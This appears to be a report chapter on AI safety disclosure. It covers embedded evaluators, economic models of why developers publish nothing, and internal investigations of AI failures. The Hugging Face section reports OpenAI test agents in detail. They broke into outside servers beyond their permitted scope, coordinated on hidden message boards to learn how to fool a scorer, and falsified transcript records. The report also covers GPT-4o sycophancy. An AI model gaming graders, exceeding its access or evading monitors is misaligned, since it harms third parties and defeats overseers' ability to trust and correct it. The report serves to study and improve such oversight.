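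The terms of outside testing have varied widely. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got access to the finished model and its raw reasoning, but it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and some risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

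Both companies promised something like this in September 2026, and Anthropic acted first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

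On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four groups of assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. Apollo may explain publicly what it was not allowed to see. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to find out how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. The results should help readers judge how far they can trust the scores in OpenAI's system cards.

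Several researchers think OpenAI's terms for assessors fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

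Readers don't always see more evidence when evaluators get more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and Cotra would want readers to judge that kind of evidence for themselves.

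METR had at least secured the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Earlier redactions had mattered less. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference, since information about a company's research speed is more valuable to competitors than most test results.

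Some critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports in public, and these ties don't make its findings wrong, but they make it more important for readers to see the evidence.

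Funding raises a similar question. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

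### Why the UK institute did not test Mythos 5.1

Government testers don't depend on developers for funding, but many depend on them for access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements. In April 2026, the institute found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

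Anthropic gave no direct reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. In its launch announcement, the company said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release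 at the start of September, which doesn't quite fit the official's account. Anthropic declined to comment, so the link between the request and its decision remains an inference.

The US government dropped the request in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. When Mythos 5.1 launched, people deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's own results had no UK assessment to compare them with.

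## Why many developers publish nothing

Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined have their own safety card. The other makers could publish one too, and a well-known argument in economics implies that they would. If customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent, every company except the worst gains by revealing how good its product is. This argument rests on assumptions that rarely hold for AI products, and what a company's silence implies depends on which assumption fails.

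### The unraveling argument

Suppose each firm sells one product, and the products' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Each firm knows its own score and can prove it for free, but can't lie about it. Buyers will pay $1 for every point of safety they expect.

If all the firms stay silent, buyers expect an average product and offer $50. A firm with a score of 80 can then earn $30 more by publishing, and every other firm above 50 also gains. Once those firms publish, the remaining scores run from 0 to 50, so buyers offer the silent firms only $25. Firms above 25 then publish, the offer falls to $12.50, and this continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unraveling.

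Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller may print any true minimum on the label. Buyers can infer that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can infer that a box with a blank label is empty. This works even if the seller has no competitors, because the pressure to disclose comes from buyers' suspicion.

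Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a model of a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything missing is bad, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism," so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In that case, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. Suppose a product has 20 test results, spread evenly between 0 and 100. The three best will average about 90, while all 20 average 50. A careful buyer can work out that the other 17 results are no higher than the lowest of the three, but not how much lower they are. A developer picking a few benchmark scores for a launch page is much like Milgrom's salesman.

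If unraveling worked everywhere, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review the research on why it often fails. They list eight assumptions behind the basic result, including that disclosure costs nothing, that sellers know their own quality, that quality has a single dimension, and that buyers will pay for any improvement in quality.

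Safety claims about AI are often hard for a buyer to check, and Grossman limited the argument to claims that someone can verify easily, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to check, and so is "our tutor is safe for children". Where quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty, such as a car maker's promise to pay if the car breaks down. A warranty would be difficult for a chatbot, because the buyer and seller would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and a parent may never see the conversation in which it happened.

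### When publishing costs money

Testing a product, writing up the results and having someone check them all cost money. Call the cost *c* dollars per customer, and suppose that firms with scores below some cut-off *t* stay silent. Silent products then have an average score of *t*/2, so buyers offer *t*/2 dollars for one. A firm exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

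If publishing costs $20, the lowest-scoring 40% of firms stay silent, and buyers offer $20 for their products. A firm with a score of 35 could sell its product for $35 by publishing, but it would keep only $15 after the cost. It therefore stays silent and accepts $20, even though buyers underrate its product. If the cost reaches $50, no firm gains by publishing.

Much of the cost of a verified report doesn't depend on how many customers a firm has, which puts small firms at a disadvantage. Suppose a report costs $40,000. In a market where each firm has 1,000 customers, that is $40 per customer, and the lowest 80% of firms publish nothing. If each firm has 100,000 customers, the cost is 40 cents per customer, and fewer than 1% publish nothing. Size alone could therefore produce a large gap in disclosure between OpenAI and the maker of a homework helper, even if their products were equally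 safe.

When a firm publishes nothing because of the cost, that is weak evidence against its product, because it mostly shows that the firm couldn't spread the cost. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result by Boyan Jovanovic that when cost is the only reason firms don't publish, requiring them to do so costs society more than society gains. That result may not apply to products that can hurt people, especially people other than the buyer.

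### When buyers trust a silent firm

Now make publishing free again, but suppose that a share *s* of buyers assume a silent firm is average. They offer $50 for its product, while the other buyers offer *t*/2 as before. If the firm sells equally to both groups, at the price each will pay, the cut-off is where

*t* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, so *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*).

When half the buyers are trusting, the lowest third of firms stay silent. When all buyers are trusting, only the lowest half stay silent, because a firm with an above-average product still gains by proving its quality. The two problems together keep more firms silent than either does alone. With half the buyers trusting and a cost of $20, the cut-off rises to 60.

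Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have not usually told customers their hygiene results until a law forced them to, and that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average when it publishes nothing. Buyers can also fail to notice or understand a rating, which removes much of the reward for a good one.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory test of buyers' suspicion. One participant, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of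 silence.

A small example shows why feedback would matter. Suppose a sender has a number from 1 to 5, wants the receiver to guess high, and can reveal the number or stay silent. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. If receivers repeatedly learn that the hidden numbers were 1s and 2s, they will lower their guess to about 1.5, and then a sender with a 2 does better by revealing it. Without that feedback, receivers may never lower their guess.

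People who use AI products rarely get feedback of this kind. If a homework helper gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a parent whose child uses it every day for a year will probably see nothing wrong, and won't learn what a proper test would have shown. That parent is probably fairly similar to the trusting receivers in the experiment. A large company's purchasing team is less like them, because it compares many suppliers and can ask for documents that the public never sees.

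### When buyers can't tell whether a firm has tested

Milgrom assumes that buyers can check whether a firm has reported everything it knows. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Some firms in his model have no information to disclose, and buyers can't tell them apart from firms hiding bad news.

In the running example, let *p* be the share of firms that have never tested their products. Those products have an average score of 50, but their makers have no result to publish. A tested firm at the cut-off gains nothing by publishing, so its score must equal the average of all the silent firms. Solving for the cut-off gives

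*t* = 100√*p*/(1 + √*p*).

If a quarter of firms have never tested, tested firms with scores below 33 stay silent. They make up another quarter of the market, so half of all firms publish nothing. Buyers offer $33 for a silent firm's product, midway between the average score of 50 for untested firms and about 17 for tested firms that stay silent. Even a few untested firms allow many low-scoring firms to stay silent. If only 4% of firms have never tested, 20% of the market publishes nothing.

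Of the theoretical explanations, this one fits AI agents best. Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell which of the 25 agents without published test results had been tested privately. A buyer would be too harsh in assuming that the developers of all 25 are hiding very bad results, and too generous in treating all the agents as average. The more developers skip testing, the easier it is for a company with a bad result to pass as one that never tested.

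### Reasons that apply to AI developers

Developers that publish nothing rarely explain why. Most of the reasons given publicly come from companies that do publish and are explaining why they cut certain passages. The table separates these stated reasons from those that outsiders can only infer.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| No legal duty | Inferred | Why most developers are free to stay silent |
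| The model's maker has published a card | Inferred | Missing cards for agents and apps |
| Fear of liability | Inferred | Vague claims, and tests that nobody runs |
| Fast releases | Inferred | Late or missing reports |
| Small teams | Inferred | Silence among start-ups |
| Trade secrets | Stated by Anthropic, about cuts to reports | Missing details in published reports |
| Help to attackers | Stated by Anthropic, about cuts to a report | Missing prompts and methods |
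| Running the test is a crime | Stated by some developers, about abuse imagery | Gaps in child-safety results |

Most developers have no legal duty to disclose safety information. Chae and colleagues point out that the main disclosure rules in the EU and California apply mostly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations respectively, and few products use a model of that size made by the same company. Standard model-card templates include sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them blank. But the lack of a duty can't by itself explain why developers publish nothing, because under the unraveling argument firms should disclose even when they don't have to.

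Weak demand from users would explain more of the missing documentation. Chae and colleagues found that popular open models were no better documented than the rest, and concluded that demand doesn't drive this kind of documentation. Downloads are a crude measure of what users want, but if users avoided undocumented models, the popular ones should have been at least somewhat better documented.

Buyers may also be unwilling to pay for safety when other people would suffer the harm. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, but gains little from a lower chance that the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. If companies published only for customers, they would publish least about catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about it, so they must have other audiences too, probably governments, staff and other researchers.

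An agent's maker can also rely on the card for the underlying model. The AI Agent Index describes a chain from the model's provider to the agent's builder to the organisation that deploys it, in which nobody is clearly responsible for the whole evaluation. The builder can reasonably point to the provider's tests, while the provider can reasonably reply that it can't test every product. Buyers who accept this will rate a product above average even if its maker publishes nothing. In the example where publishing is free, if half the buyers assume such a product would score 80 instead of 50, the share of the market that publishes nothing rises from a third to just over half.

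Fear of liability is a plausible motive but hard to document. Suppose the homework helper's maker finds that its product mishandles 3% of conversations about self-harm, and launches it anyway. If a pupil comes to harm, the family's lawyers could use the test report to show that the company knew about the problem, whereas a company that never ran the test would have no such report. Dranove and Jin describe a related risk that drug companies might run fewer studies if they had to disclose every finding about side effects. Fear of liability can also encourage testing and disclosure, since a court may treat a failure to test as negligence, and a clear warning may help a company defend itself. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence that lawyers review such documents, but not that they block them.

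Even a company with good results may hesitate to start publishing. According to Dranove and Jin, a seller with a high score today may fear having to disclose a lower one later. An AI developer that publishes a self-harm score for one model will face questions if it omits that score for the next. No developer in the surveys discussed here gave this reason. It would apply most to companies that release new versions often.

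Some developers release models very often. The nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis studied released 857 models, including variants, in under six years, or about one per company every three weeks. At that rate, a report that takes a month to prepare would come out after the next model. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also release models quickly and still publish long model cards for the main ones. A company could also save work by issuing one report for a family of models, or by repeating the same short set of tests each time.

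Small teams are a better explanation for the homework helper than for the well-known agents. IBM, for example, makes one of the agents that have no card of their own. A company of that size has enough staff to write a two-page report, so it more likely hasn't published one because of low demand, reliance on other documents or a decision by its lawyers.

### Good reasons to withhold details

Trade secrets and security are the best-supported reasons, since Anthropic gave both for the cuts to its 2025 pilot risk report. A company that spends months finding a better way to train a model loses some of its advantage if a safety report describes the method. Attackers can use a published list of prompts that get past a filter until the company fixes the filter, and for longer if people have already downloaded the model.

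Neither reason justifies publishing nothing. The homework helper's maker could report that it ran 300 simulated conversations about self-harm and that the helper failed in nine. If it left out the prompts that caused the failures, the report would tell an attacker very little. The maker could also fix a serious weakness before publishing the details. Disclosure is harder when the most informative evidence is also the most sensitive, as happened with METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

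Developers can't lawfully produce results for some tests. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for child sexual abuse material, focusing on images and mostly on US law. Developers usually test whether a model will produce something harmful by asking it to, but intentionally generating this material is a crime in the US. Some developers therefore report testing the model on harmless stand-ins, and others say they avoid such tests entirely. Hotlines that may lawfully hold the material for child-protection work can't run the tests either. Law enforcement can, but may lack the money or the technical skill.

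A stand-in test can still provide some evidence. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on separate pictures of blonde people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people wearing glasses, although the training data contained no examples. A model could combine ordinary pictures of children with adult sexual content in the same way, so a developer can't assume that removing illegal images from the training data is enough. The evidence is indirect, because a model may not combine every pair of subjects equally well.

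According to Kale and colleagues, one obstacle to protecting children is that developers describe their safeguards only in general terms, which leaves outside researchers with little to work on. Developers do have a reason not to publish exact filter settings, since offenders work together to get around safeguards.

A developer that can't run the direct test could still describe how it filtered its training data, report the results of its substitute tests and say that it didn't run the direct test. The ban also doesn't prevent most child-safety testing, such as checking how the homework helper answers a 12-year-old who mentions self-harm.

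## What internal investigations revealed and left out

When a developer investigates its own product's failure, it usually holds most of the evidence, so outsiders have little to compare its account with. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an exception. Hugging Face published an account of the attack, as did the company whose agents carried it out and a team of outside researchers. All three accounts cover the same few days, but they differ on some important points.

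### Six weeks of disclosures

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had logged more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous AI agent, which had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but it didn't know whose model the agent ran on. It was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data.

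OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Its models had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It identified one model as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another only as "an even more capable pre-release model". AI executives pressed for more information, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would publish it, according to Fortune (2026).

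Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on 27 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the post-mortem covered 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee noted that the agents had run every destructive command to the company's cloud services only as a simulation. The next day, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement. The unnamed model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The agents had also used accounts on four other services.

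OpenAI staff first spoke publicly about the agents' message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they used the board to share discoveries and divide up work. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem after an outage in early July. The full reports came out on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face ended the attack.

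OpenAI already knew about the message board when it published its first findings, which it called preliminary. In its August report, OpenAI says that on 20 July, the day before its admission, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

The July statement also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The August report gives a less flattering account. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm went off about activity inside OpenAI's network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Staff connected the two on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

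### Where the August reports differ

OpenAI's report covers a longer period and more of the company's own conduct, but the report from METR and Redwood gives much more information about what the agents did and why.

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Number of agents | No count | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
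| Motive | Finding solutions to the test | Mainly learning how the test was scored |
| Falsified records | No effect on the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts |
| Missed warnings | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Outside the agreed scope |
| Causes in training | Some cheating earned rewards | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI's report lists 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code, 14 working credentials they found and four private code repositories they downloaded, but it omits how many agents took part. Readers need that number to judge whether a few agents misbehaved or most of them would have. METR and Redwood found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were probably a small minority.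 METR and Redwood give no exact total, and OpenAI redacted some quantities from their report.

Counts also help readers judge how representative an anecdote is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR and Redwood searched their transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

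The disagreement about motive affects what a developer should fix. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. If that were their only motive, keeping solutions out of reach would do much to prevent a repeat. According to METR and Redwood, however, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours. By their account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn enough about the scorer to fool it, because they expected it to check how they had obtained the flag.

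OpenAI's blog post is closer to the outsiders' version than OpenAI's report is. In the post, OpenAI acknowledges that most agents already had the right flag but believed it wasn't enough. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, probably have the better account of the motive, because they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them and examined those agents' written reasoning. They say only that fooling the scorer seems to have mattered more than looking for solutions, so some agents may also have been looking for solutions.

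The two reports are hardest to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR and Redwood found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though every case they saw was a small and obvious test. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but METR and Redwood guessed that a scorer would have read transcripts like theirs. They found no sign that agents had manipulated their written reasoning, which is reassuring because OpenAI's new monitors rely partly on that reasoning.

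OpenAI's report is the only source on the origins of the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found cases in training where agents had earned rewards for cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got access to the original and copied it. The rate at which agents probed systems they weren't supposed to touch then rose during a training run that contributed to the main model.

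These findings are useful to other developers, who may have impossible tasks in their own tests without knowing it. An outsider would need the training records to check the findings.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of internet access that the company had forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

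The same service went down on 4 July because of the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness it had found. This work also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new board by 8 July and access to Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

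OpenAI says that the board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July, yet its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't say whether the information failed to reach those leaders or reached them in a form that didn't show why it mattered. It also doesn't say whom the team in May told, or why the on-call staff thought it safe to let the run continue. When it published the report, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

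The company's two documents differ in their assessment of the delay. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while according to the blog post, they "should have". The blog post's wording is close to an admission that someone made a mistake, which the technical report leaves open.

No outsider examined OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, because the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded them. OpenAI's admissions of failure are believable, as such admissions from companies usually are, but readers can't tell whether they are complete.

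OpenAI's more favourable claims deserve more caution. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's production set-up. It gives no false-alarm rate for the first claim and no sample size for the second. It also says it used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its review of past runs. If the current system includes those improvements, catching this incident is an easy test.

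One of the fixes addresses a known failure. When OpenAI's monitors raise a severe alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have covered an alert as serious as the one on 27 June. In August, OpenAI was still planning other changes, such as defining which behaviour requires escalation and which teams must respond.

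### What three people could check in six days

The outside team, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, visited OpenAI three times. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out the agents' earlier use of message boards, which began in May, and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which continued until 19 July.

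Access to data was a bigger problem. The team started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 when the researchers asked for more, and provided the full message board late on the last day of the first visit. During the second visit, the researchers took a random sample of messages to see how much they were missing. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an author. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

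OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already provided. This time the researchers could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their collection. That result is still consistent with about 5% of the messages coming from agents they never saw, a much smaller gap than before.

The fuller data changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). In early August, the team had been willing to publish using the smaller dataset, with a warning about its gaps. That version would still have misstated or omitted some of the most important points.

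Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

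Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR and Redwood warn that their anecdotes may therefore portray the agents too favorably or make them look more impressive than they were. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

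The investigators searched the full collection for 12 particular kinds of behaviour. For three of them, including attempts to evade security checks, they didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis, so the lack of findings is very little evidence that the behaviour didn't occur.

OpenAI could remove anything non-public from METR and Redwood's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR and Redwood marked many of the cuts and said they knew of no other redactions important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but this pressure, which few investigators admit to, is relevant when judging the report.

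Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with bringing in outside investigators, but object that the company chose them and decided what they saw. They consider this inadequate for what they call the first major breakout of an advanced model. METR and Redwood describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, and the improvement in their data supports that. But the researchers had no power to demand the fuller data and got it because OpenAI chose to provide it, which supports Jackson and Ford's objection.

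### Details missing from both reports

In a later article, Forlini points out that OpenAI's report doesn't include the prompt the company gave the agents. According to METR and Redwood's summary of the prompt, OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The exact wording would help other developers, because a small change in instructions can alter how an agent behaves when it gets stuck.

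OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, which METR and Redwood estimate accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI cited intellectual property, which is a plausible reason, but withholding the details makes it harder for other companies to judge whether they are training something similar. The outside team also couldn't run the model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

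In July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report adds that on 19 July a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but its later training was different. The July statement was accurate, but a customer waiting for Astra would also have wanted to know that a related model had done this.

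Other companies learned less than Hugging Face did. OpenAI's August report describes two of the four outside accounts in some detail and refers to one of the services only as "Organization 1". OpenAI's July update had also mentioned a few accounts that agents accessed during other tests. METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate some questions, including whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern.

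### A teddy bear's safety audit

Most investigations attract much less scrutiny. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, which included tests of several AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 talking bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told testers where to find knives, matches and other dangerous household objects. In longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail.

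FoloToy suspended sales and announced an internal safety audit. It said the audit would cover the model, the content filters, data protection and safeguards for children, with help from outside experts. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models. Before the end of the month, FoloToy put Kumma back on sale after what it described as a week of review and testing. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and added new safety rules.

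FoloToy's relaunch statement didn't explain why the bear had behaved as it did. The cause could have been FoloToy's instructions to the model, a missing filter or a failure that appeared only after many exchanges, and each needs a different repair. The statement also didn't say how many children had heard similar replies, how many conversations the company had tested or how often the repaired bear still failed. It named no outside expert who had confirmed the result.

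A parent reading the statement could not tell whether the audit was thorough. It could have been, and a small company might fix a bad filter in a week.

FoloToy could have solved much of this problem with little work, because PIRG had already found the failures. It could have repeated PIRG's conversations 50 times each on the old and new versions and published both failure rates. PIRG could then have bought another bear and checked the results. FoloToy wouldn't have needed to reveal trade secrets, and it could have left the sexual content out of the report.

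### Two explanations for a flattering chatbot

In spring 2025 OpenAI published two accounts of the same failure three days apart. On 25 April it had finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing their ideas even when it should have challenged them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on 29 April. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model supportive but insincere. It promised better training and more testing by users. OpenAI didn't reveal in this account whether anyone at the company had noticed the problem before the launch.

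OpenAI reported on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reaction, and conceded that this was the wrong decision.

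The May account also gave a more specific cause. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment removing the new signal to measure its effect.

The second account is far more useful because it describes a decision. Other developers can learn from it that a good trial result may hide a problem that experienced testers notice. The testers had doubts before the launch, so OpenAI didn't need a long investigation to discover them. It may have needed a few days to confirm the details, or published more because the first explanation hadn't satisfied people.

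OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a score. It also said it would add sycophancy to its launch checks. Outsiders could follow up on the second promise, and OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported sycophancy results in August 2025. They can't easily tell whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch.

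Neither account stated how many people had used the faulty version or how often it had endorsed something dangerous. No outside investigator checked the explanation. Users could document the flattery with screenshots, but only OpenAI could see what had caused it.

### What made some accounts more informative

Outside checking helped, but the GPT-4o case shows that a company can publish something useful without it. In its May account, OpenAI named the warning, its reason for ignoring it and the resulting decision, while FoloToy named only improvements in its statement. OpenAI's Hugging Face report is likewise strongest on the alarms in May, June and July, and weaker in its claims about how well the new monitors would have worked.

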